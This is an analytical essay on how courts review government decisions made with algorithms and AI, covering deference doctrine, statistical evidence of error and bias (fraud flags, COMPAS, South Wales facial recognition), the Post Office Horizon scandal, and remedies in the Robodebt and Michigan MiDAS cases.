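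The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on agency expertise, *Seven County* (2025), favours agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after producing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court wanted more analysis of the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the detail and scope of such reports. An agency could cite the case when a claimant argues that it should have tested its software more. But the statute in *Seven County* only requires agencies to study environmental effects and does not dictate what they decide. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on cases where an agency did no testing at all, or where a person has lost something the law entitled her to.

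### Whether a learned model can pass

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr have made the best-known case that agencies can use machine learning under existing law. *Regulating by Robot* (2017) examines the main American doctrines, including due process, equal protection and the duty to give reasons, and concludes that responsible uses could satisfy them. They develop their argument about opacity in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018). Courts have never required an agency to explain every step inside a technical instrument. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can justify a model by explaining its purpose, the data behind it and how well it performs, and that judges will defer on the technical details, as they did in *Baltimore Gas*.

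Much then depends on how the agency tests the tool. Coglianese writes in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* that agencies must validate that a tool "performs as intended" and achieves a justified aim. For a recurring task, such as predicting safety breaches, an agency can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but it cannot do this for a decision it makes only once. ChatGPT told Coglianese that the EPA should lower its ozone limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The EPA sets only one national limit for ozone, so there is no record of how often such answers are right. The agency would still have to study the health evidence and the alternatives itself, and the chatbot's answer would add little to its legal defence.

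He goes further and argues that it would almost certainly be arbitrary for an agency to refuse to use a tool that has proved better than people. That seems too strong. *State Farm* requires an agency to consider an obvious alternative, not to adopt the most accurate one, and an agency might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate method that it can explain to the people affected.

In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Arvind Salem disputes the broader argument. Under *State Farm*, agencies may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. An agency that uses an opaque model cannot know which factors it has relied on, particularly if a vendor trained the model on internet text that the agency never saw. Good average performance doesn't answer this objection, because a model could be accurate overall and still count someone's race against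 them.

One reply is that human officials have hidden motives too, and courts cope by checking the procedure and the stated reasons. Salem answers that courts accept this because they have no choice about human officials, while an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and the law protects those who report wrongdoing. He is persuasive that the safeguards differ, but he overstates how little an agency can learn. It can rerun a file with the race or address changed, although it can't test every possible influence this way, and it can't run the test at all if the vendor refuses access.

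### Deferring to an agency that bought its system

The argument from *Baltimore Gas* depends on the agency being an expert. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employed people who understood nuclear waste and had made the disputed assumption themselves. Houston's school district had never checked the scores it bought from SAS, so it had no expertise on their accuracy for a judge to defer to. Deferring to the district would in practice mean trusting SAS, a company with a contract to protect and no authority from any legislature.

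Buying a system can also hide policy choices. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that agencies treat machine learning as procurement even though a system's design contains policy choices, and that choices made this way fail the arbitrary-and-capricious test. In Ruth's case, someone chose the score of 80 that triggers a suspension. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous childminders but also suspend more safe ones. If the vendor set 80 as the default and nobody at the agency asked why, the agency has no reasoning for a court to review. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group, raises a similar concern about SweetREX, a federal tool for cutting regulations that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The government is unlikely to know fully how Google trained the model, but it has to account for decisions made using it.

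Agencies could answer that they often rely on instruments they did not build, as police forces do with breath testers. A police force can test those against samples of known strength, and an agency can do something similar with a scoring system. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that agencies have staff decide a random group of cases by hand and compare the results with the software's. An agency that did this would know how its system performed on its own cases, even without seeing the code, and a judge could sensibly defer to that knowledge. The method depends on the staff's judgment, though, and will not reveal a bias they share with the software.

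So it seems better for courts to defer to an agency only on what it has checked. If it tested the model on city files, courts should defer to it about cities. Sales goes further, suggesting that when a public authority cannot explain how its system works, English courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and require a human official to make it again. The presumption would give agencies a strong reason to demand information about a system before they sign a contract. It might also rule out some accurate systems, unless courts accepted good test results as a kind of explanation.

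### Less trust in official explanations

American judges ordinarily presume that officials did their jobs properly and gave their real reasons, a rule called the presumption of regularity. The presumption makes automated decisions harder to challenge because claimants rarely have the evidence to rebut it. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), rejecting the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived the explanation.

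Courts have withheld the presumption more often since January 2025. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents the kinds of official conduct that led judges to do so. It covers litigation against one administration, so courts may still apply the presumption to a state benefits office. Trial judges who have become more sceptical must still follow *Seven County*.

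In the dispute over the humanities grants, which involved AI, McMahon applied *State Farm* to the government's first set of documents in December 2025, before the final ruling. The documents contained no explanation of how the grants were selected, so she could not tell whether the agency had looked at the relevant evidence or ignored something important. She later found that the government had misrepresented that set as complete.

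The documents that the government then had to produce included ChatGPT's explanations, some of which would have been hard to defend as reasoned decisions. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, ChatGPT answered that the project related to diversity, equity and inclusion, summarised it, and added "#DEI" without identifying any connection. The agency's acting chairman testified that another explanation, about digitising old books with movable flaps, "mischaracterizes the grant". Under *State Farm*, a court can set aside a decision if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence, although McMahon's final ruling rested on other grounds. Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can check the output.

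In *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a federal court ruled that Defense Secretary Hegseth had acted arbitrarily and capriciously in designating the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. The court accepted that the department could choose its own AI vendor but called the wider measures against the company "illegal and baseless". Although the case concerned a supplier of AI rather than a decision made with AI, it is relevant to deference because the government had invoked security, a subject on which judges usually give officials wide discretion.

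A Canadian judge has applied *Vavilov* to a decision prepared with software. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected that the visa officer had used Chinook, a program for processing applications. The judge replied that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to decide whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether artificial intelligence had contributed. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, predicts that American courts will treat new regulations in much the same way. If a regulation is well reasoned on its face, they are unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless outside evidence suggests that it relied on AI too much. This approach is fair when officials have done the reasoning themselves. But the humanities grantees learned about ChatGPT only after a court refused to accept the government's first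 set of documents, and a court might never refuse the documents of an agency that used a chatbot to write more convincing reasons.

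## Testing a system for error and discrimination

A court that doubts an agency's documents can examine the system's results instead, even if the system is secret or too complex to follow. The court needs a set of cases for which somebody reliable has worked out the right answer. It also has to interpret the resulting percentages correctly, and it can easily make a mistake, as the judge in *Trout* did.

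### What a fraud flag proves

Suppose a benefits agency runs fraud-detection software on 100,000 people's claims, 2% of which are fraudulent. The software catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

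Of the 6,500 people the software flags, about 75% (4,900) are honest. As with the flagged teachers, this happens because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters, here by 49 to 1. The agency could truthfully tell a court that its false positive rate, the share of honest people it wrongly flags, is 5%. A judge might take this to mean that a flagged person is 95% likely to be a fraudster, when the real figure is about 25%.

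The agency could also truthfully say that the software classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly, but that figure means very little because a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

These figures support using the software to choose whom to investigate, because the agency would find about 130 frauds instead of 1,600 if it picked 6,500 claims at random. The figures don't support stopping payments as soon as the software flags a claim, because the agency would then cut off three honest people for every fraudster.

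A flag raises the chance that an individual claimant committed fraud from 2% to about 25%. An agency that has to show fraud is more likely than not should therefore lose if the flag is its only evidence. But a 75% chance that she did not commit fraud doesn't prove her innocence. If the agency also has payslips from a job she never declared, the error rate of the software that prompted the investigation hardly matters.

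The agency may not know all these numbers. If it investigates only flagged claims, it never learns how much fraud it missed. It could check a random sample of unflagged claims, but only 0.43% of them are fraudulent, so a sample of 200 would have about a 42% chance of containing no fraud. The agency would need much more evidence than that to verify a vendor's assertion that its system catches 80% of fraud.

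### What a sample of decisions proves

A court can also measure errors in finished decisions. Suppose an agency has refused 40,000 applications, and the court orders experienced officials to decide 200 of them again without seeing the original results. The officials find that 30 of the refusals, or 15%, were wrong.

The true error rate for all 40,000 refusals could be somewhat higher or lower than the 15% found in the sample of 200. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 10% to 20%, so the agency has probably made between 4,000 and 8,000 wrong refusals.

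The width of the range depends almost entirely on the number of files in the sample, so an agency's objection that 200 files are only 0.5% of the total would be weak. The same 200 files would be nearly as informative about 4 million refusals. The agency would have a better objection if the files were badly chosen. If the claimant's lawyers took all 200 from people who had complained, for example, the 15% would be little evidence about everyone else. The two sides also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, since a missing signature is different from a wrong refusal.

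The sample is good evidence that the agency has a problem, but it doesn't show that any particular refusal was wrong. Without more information, a given applicant's refusal is still 85% likely to be right, so she needs evidence from her own file. A very high error rate can itself suggest that an individual decision was wrong, as in Michigan, where the state found that about 93% of the automated fraud findings it rechecked were wrong.

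Testing for discrimination usually takes a larger sample than measuring the overall error rate. If 20 of the 200 applicants were disabled and 5 of them had been wrongly refused, their error rate would be 25%, compared with 14% for the other 180. But with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 50%, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the officials checked 400 files from each group and found the same percentages, the intervals would be about 21% to 29% and 11% to 17%, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

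### Facial recognition in South Wales

From 2017, South Wales Police used cameras and NeoFace Watch software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this. The Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) is the leading English ruling on a public body's duty to check software for bias.

The police relied on a review by one of their officers, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from about a year of use.

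| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell said he had seen no bias. Alerts about women were wrong more often, but he noted that a number of them mainly involved two people on the watchlist whose features were so generic that they matched many faces. He classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones as white north European.

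He could not tell from his figures whether the software was biased, because he didn't know how many people of each sex or ethnicity had walked past the cameras. If the crowds had contained 50,000 men and 50,000 women, the software would have falsely matched men at about one and a half times the rate for women. If there had been 80,000 men and 20,000 women, it would have falsely matched women at 2.7 times the rate for men. The police deleted nearly all the unmatched faces almost immediately to protect people's privacy, so nobody could recover the numbers.

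The judges accepted this but said that the software still needed testing because it could have a built-in bias. A police force can run such a test on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it knows. The National Physical Laboratory did so in 2023 for the South Wales and London forces. It found that false matches did not differ significantly between ethnic groups at stricter settings, but that Black people were falsely matched more often at looser ones. The police choose the setting, so their choice can affect whether the software discriminates.

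Bridges won without proving that the software was biased. He relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. The lower court had rejected this argument because there was no evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss. The police had never checked the software for bias or had anyone independent check it.

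The police also argued that officers reviewed every match before stopping anyone. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that this review did not address the police's failure to find out whether the system was biased. The police also produced a statement from an employee of the vendor's group, who said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges thought his reluctance might be understandable but held that the police could not meet their own duty by relying on his statement.

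*Bridges* makes a claimant's task much easier, since showing that an agency ran no test is simpler than showing what the test would have found. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) welcome the judgment's guidance on what public bodies must do to identify discrimination. But the equality duty governs how an agency makes a decision, not the result. An agency that investigates a disparity properly can satisfy the duty and keep the system, although a claimant could still argue that the system itself discriminates unlawfully.

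### The dispute over COMPAS

Even with complete figures, two sides can disagree about whether a system is biased. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disputed this. Two months later, in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the report, among other sources, when it ordered a caution about race.

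The journalists had compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrest records for the following two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
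| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the finding that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been given a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe relied on the finding that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with those scores reoffended. In its view, a judge who trusted the scores would therefore not be treating Black defendants unfairly.

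Both calculations are correct. They differ because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. A simpler example shows why this difference matters. Two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 500 in the first group and 200 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a tool catches 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

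| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The developer could reduce group A's false positive rate by requiring a higher score before flagging people in that group, but the tool would then catch fewer of the group's reoffenders and apply a different standard to each group.

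A tool cannot equalise both kinds of error across groups and also make its scores mean the same thing for each group unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this result soon after the dispute began.

To judge whether a tool is fair, a court therefore has to decide which inequality the law forbids, a legal question that a statistician cannot answer. If a high score sends someone to prison, the false positive rate seems especially important, because it measures the harm to people who would not have reoffended. If a high score brings an offer of drug treatment, it may matter more that people who need help are equally likely to get the offer in each group.

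Later research weakened some of the claims on both sides. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake also affected Northpointe's preferred measure but left the false positive rates essentially unchanged. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in reoffending rates comes from policing, and a tool trained on arrests will reproduce it.

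It is also unclear whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than untrained people or a simple formula. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. People recruited online who read a short description of each defendant did about as well, and so did a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that algorithms did better than people who weren't told after each case whether they had been right, which is closer to how judges work. The finding about the formula seems more important for a court, because an agency has less excuse for using a secret tool if a formula that anyone can check performs as well.

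### Who has to prove it

The claimant normally has to prove that a decision was unlawful. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a defendant who says a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than showing that it was likely.

Who has to prove what varies between countries. A comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* considers an imaginary unemployed man, Mr Capone, who has to repay his benefits and pay a penalty after software flags him for possible fraud. An organisation supporting him argues that the software discriminates against foreigners. Xixin Wang writes that in China the agency would have to prove that the software did not discriminate, and might have to disclose the system's parameters. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer think a German court would uphold the demand for repayment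 even if the software screened foreigners more often, because Capone has to prove that he was unemployed and can't, although the state would have to prove the fraud.

The German approach has some logic, since bias in choosing whom to investigate doesn't show that the findings are wrong. But it gives the agency little reason to fix the bias. If foreigners and citizens cheat equally often and the agency investigates only foreigners, every fraudster it catches will be foreign, and each will lose in court.

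Evidence of the pattern may be available without a lawsuit. Zußner (2026) explains in *Case 6* that an Austrian campaign group could use freedom-of-information law to ask how many citizens and non-citizens the software had flagged. These counts have the same gap as the police figures in *Bridges*, so the group should also ask how many people in each category had claimed the benefit.

Sales proposes that an agency should have to explain its system once there are signs of a systemic problem. This would help claimants who have some evidence but not enough to prove their case. He compares the proposal with *Abaco*, a 2023 case from the Bahamas in which campaigners objected to having to put up money to cover their opponents' legal costs. They said this would end their case, but they lost because they had not disclosed whether their supporters could pay. By the same reasoning, an agency's failure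 to explain its software would count against it. Sales also suggests that the duty of inquiry from the 1976 *Tameside* case could require an agency to examine the risk of bias before adopting a system.

He doesn't define what counts as a sign of a systemic problem. A random sample with a 15% error rate should qualify, and so should a long run of successful appeals on the same point. A few complaints probably shouldn't, because any system that handles 100,000 claims will produce some. The threshold should be fairly low, because at that stage the agency would only have to explain itself. If it had already tested its system, it could answer with the results.

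### When the whole system is on trial

Claimants in England face another difficulty if they challenge a system as a whole. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a man with convictions for sexual offences against children challenged government guidance on when police should tell members of the public about an offender's past. He argued that the guidance created too great a risk that police would do so without first hearing from the offender.

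Earlier cases had asked whether a policy created an "unacceptable risk" of unlawful decisions. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test, unanimously overruling a long line of Court of Appeal decisions (Knight and Moffett, 2021). A court must now ask whether officials can follow the policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the start that its requirements will lead them to handle a "material and identifiable number of cases" unlawfully. The judges thought the old test gave no criterion for how much risk was too much. They also warned that it could draw courts into a statistical exercise they were poorly equipped to carry out. Sales, who wrote the judgment with Lord Burnett, repeated the warning in his 2025 lecture.

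Under *R (A)*, the lawfulness of the agency's instructions would depend on what officials must do when the fraud software flags someone. If they must stop payment after every flag, but the law allows this only with proof of fraud, the instructions require unlawful decisions. If they must investigate each flag with an open mind, they can follow the instructions lawfully, and the 4,900 wrong flags don't make the instructions unlawful. A claimant would then have to show that officials were not really investigating, or find another ground.

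The warning about statistics is reasonable when a judge would have to choose an acceptable error rate without guidance from the law. No statute sets the maximum at 5%, 15% or any other figure. But *R (A)* concerned written guidance, which a judge can assess by reading it. Nobody can tell how often a learned model will be wrong by reading the instructions for using it. It would be odd if an agency could avoid scrutiny of the model's error rate because its instructions to staff were lawful.

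*R (A)* also does not prevent claimants from using statistics as evidence on other grounds of review. In *Bridges* the court did not compare error rates but still held that the police should have investigated them. In *Johnson*, the universal credit case, the claimants could use people's paydays to identify those the computer would treat unfairly. A court could likewise use a sample to decide whether an agency acted irrationally by ignoring a known fault, without setting a maximum error rate for every public body.

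### Experts and cross-examination

Someone has to explain these figures to the judge. Sales expects that courts may have to hear experts in person and let each side question the other's experts, which would make cases slower and more expensive. English courts already do this when an agency's power depends on a fact that the court must decide for itself. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that when a council disputes a young asylum seeker's claim to be a child, the court must decide whether the claim is true. If a council relied on software that estimates ages from photographs, a court could hear experts on how accurate it was.

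In *Bridges* the experts gave their conflicting evidence only in writing. Anil Jain, an American computer scientist, said that facial recognition systems often have biases and that nobody could rule one out here without the details of the training data. He acknowledged that he couldn't tell whether this system discriminated. The Court of Appeal declined to choose between him and the vendor's witness, saying that this was not its role in judicial review. It didn't need to choose, because the police lost for failing to investigate whether the system discriminated. A claimant who says that the software miscalculated her benefit may need the court to decide which expert is right.

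The court can avoid much of the cost by settling the method before anyone sees the results. The parties could appoint one expert together, agree on how to draw the sample and what counts as an error, and limit cross-examination to whatever they still dispute. Neither side could then run several tests and submit only the one that most helps its case.

Cross-examination is most useful when an expert offers a single impressive percentage. If the agency's expert testifies that the fraud software is 95% accurate, the claimant's lawyer can ask whether that means 95% of all claims, 95% of honest claims or 95% of flagged claims. The lawyer can also ask who decided which test claims were fraudulent and whether the agency has changed the cutoff since. In the example above, a judge would learn from the answers within a few minutes that the relevant figure is 25% rather than 95%, which a written statement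 might never have made clear.

In the United States, proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now and described plans to study a revised version. The rule would matter mainly in trials, including civil lawsuits over constitutional rights, and less where a judge reviews a federal agency's decision on the agency's own record.

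### The presumption that computers work

English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, which makes computer evidence harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer's output in a criminal case to show that the computer was operating properly and that nobody had misused it. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing section 69. According to Computer Weekly, the prosecuting organisations the Commission consulted included the Post Office. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000, leaving the presumption in its place.

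The Post Office went on to prosecute hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, using figures from Horizon, an unreliable accounting system. A sub-postmaster could overcome the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its contractor, Fujitsu, held that evidence in their records. Sub-postmasters eventually obtained it in a civil lawsuit, *Bates v Post Office*. In 2019 the judge heard experts from both sides, examined Fujitsu's log of known errors and found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

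In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on changing the presumption (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), but she withdrew the amendment, hoping the government would offer something. A redrafted version attracted support from several parties in March. Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to the trade publication GRIP (*UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). The bill became law on 8 May 2026. It is unclear whether the amendment survived, so lawyers should check the final Act before relying on the presumption in a criminal case.

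The case for reform is strong, but simply restoring section 69 could be burdensome because prosecutors now rely on computer records in a huge number of mostly routine cases. A court could require more proof that the computer was reliable when its output is the main evidence, as it was against many sub-postmasters, and less when a record such as a phone bill confirms what witnesses saw.

These proposals concern criminal trials, so they would not directly change judicial review. The presumption is only that a computer was working properly, so an agency that wants to rely on a prediction still needs evidence that the prediction is accurate. Software that flags 4,900 honest people may be working as its designers intended. The presumption is more relevant to faults like the one in *Yorston*, where a program overwrote conviction dates. Yorston could show the fault by comparing the printout with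 what he knew of his own history, but someone refused a benefit because of a score has no such record to compare it with.

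## What courts order when a system is unlawful

When a judge finds that a human official made an unlawful decision, setting it aside usually solves the problem. But a faulty program has probably made the same mistake about thousands of other people, most of whom have not sued and may not know anything went wrong.

### Six possible orders

The agency in the earlier example refused 40,000 applications, about 6,000 of them wrongly. If one of the wrongly refused applicants wins her case, the court could make one or more of the following orders.

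| Order | Advantage | Drawback when thousands share the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside her refusal | She is free of an unlawful decision | The other refusals stand |
| Send her application back | The body that the legislature chose still decides | The agency may run the same program again |
| Stop the system | It makes no new mistakes | It also stops making correct decisions, and payments may be late |
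| Suspend the order during repairs | The agency has time to fix the fault | The program may harm more people in the meantime |
| Reopen past decisions | People who never sued can benefit | It takes staff time, and old records may be gone |
| Award money | It can cover losses that a new decision can't undo, such as an eviction | Each person may have to prove a loss |

The first two orders can help other people if the judge also declares what the law requires and the government follows it. After the ruling in *Johnson*, ministers changed the universal credit rules for everyone with the same payday problem. But English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the error. An agency could try to show this by running the claimant's file through a corrected program.

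In the United States, it has become harder to get a court order that stops a system for everyone. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably have no general power to issue injunctions protecting people who are not parties to the case. Claimants can still bring a class action, which is how the order in the humanities grants case covered so many grantees.

Reopening past decisions may be cheaper than agencies suggest. At half an hour per file, checking all 40,000 refusals would take 20,000 hours, about a year's work for 12 people. It would cost far less if the agency could identify the affected cases from its data, as it could from the paydays in *Johnson*. The agency could save more by inviting people to ask for a review, but that would help only those who replied.

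Damages are the hardest remedy to get. English courts don't award them just because a decision was unlawful, so the claimant needs a separate legal claim, such as negligence or a breach of human rights.

### Sparing a system that mostly works

English judges can choose the remedy, but rarely refuse one without good reason. Sales quotes an old judicial statement that the law must be obeyed "even if chaos should result". But he finds it difficult to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and still granted the remedy. In several cases, judges have treated harm to the public as a further reason to refuse. He suggests that courts may need to design orders that do justice to the parties without forcing an authority to scrap "an expensive and generally effective AI system", and that give the authority time to fix the system.

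Since 2022, English courts have had an express power to delay the effect of an order that quashes a decision, or to limit that effect to the future. American courts sometimes return a decision to a federal agency but leave it in force, after weighing the seriousness of the error against the disruption that setting it aside would cause.

Sales has a good point about a program that pays 95 people correctly for every 5 it underpays, because switching it off could leave all 100 without money. His suggestion is riskier for a program used to accuse people of fraud or demand repayment. The agency itself will claim that its system is generally effective, and it may be counting the money it recovered unlawfully as a success. A court could reasonably let the agency keep using such a program to choose cases for investigation, but forbid it to collect money based only on the program's output. The court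 could also set a deadline for the repairs and require test results before lifting the restriction.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 an Australian government program compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their income in tax records. The tax figures covered longer periods, so the program divided them evenly into fortnights. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that this income averaging was unreliable because many recipients have casual or intermittent work, so their average income is not what they earned in a particular fortnight.

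Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. He truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The program spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treats him as having earned A$500 in each. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100, the program calculates that the government overpaid him by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. It therefore produces a debt of A$2,600, although he owes nothing.

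The man could avoid the debt by explaining the difference, perhaps with payslips that were several years old. If he didn't, the government treated the calculated amount as a debt and could take the money from his later benefits, tax refunds or bank account. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people this way, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

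Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected income averaging in many cases. The government did not appeal these rulings or change its policy. The Canberra Times quotes the later Royal Commission's finding that, after tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against averaging in 2017, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Accepting defeat in individual cases allowed the government to keep using the method on everyone else.

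In November 2019, the government conceded that a debt Deanna Amato had challenged in the Federal Court was invalid. The court declared it invalid by consent, so no judge had to rule on the scheme after a contested hearing. The government also announced that month that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator. A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz began on 19 November.

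Justice Murphy approved the settlement of the Prygodicz case on 11 June 2021. He declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid unless there was other evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government paid A$112 million on top of the refunds it had already promised. After legal costs of A$8.4 million, this left an average of about A$263 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified. Another 202,000 received nothing, mainly because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements instead of averages, but they still lost their right to bring similar claims.

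Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation.

### The second Robodebt settlement

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that the government set up in August 2022, uncovered the evidence that Murphy had not seen. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the claimants' lawyers had lacked access to it because it was not relevant to the claims they had made. In 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked the court to let them challenge the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to new terms in 2025.

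In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach set aside the approval of the earlier settlement and approved the new one on 23 June 2026. He also let the claimants add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Beach noted that the government had continued the Robodebt scheme despite legal advice that averaging was unlawful. The government settled without admitting liability.

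The government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the settlement. Under the proposed terms, people whose money the government had taken could choose either a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750 or an individual assessment, capped at A$20,000 for distress and similar harm and A$50,000 for personal injury. Some bereaved relatives could also claim, as could some people from whom the government had demanded money but collected none. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first debts, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

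The 2021 settlement was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, so courts should be cautious about treating such settlements as final. A court could approve a settlement but let claimants return to court if it emerges that officials withheld or concealed what they knew. Governments settle partly for certainty, and this would give them less of it.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a similar method in October 2013, with harsher consequences. Its MiDAS program looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, sometimes spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. It then sent the person a questionnaire, and anyone who failed to return it or chose certain multiple-choice answers received a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended.

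Grant Bauserman collected benefits until March 2014. That December the agency told him that he had deliberately misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He objected on time, but the agency still took his tax refund on 16 June 2015. He sued on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency withdrew its findings and then returned his money.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. A separate federal lawsuit ended in an agreement in early 2017. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement as codifying changes the agency had already made.

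The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers the complete review.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
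|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The review therefore shows that the program could not distinguish honest mistakes from fraud, which mattered because a fraud finding brought heavy penalties. It does not show that 85% of the people the program flagged for fraud had been paid correctly. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

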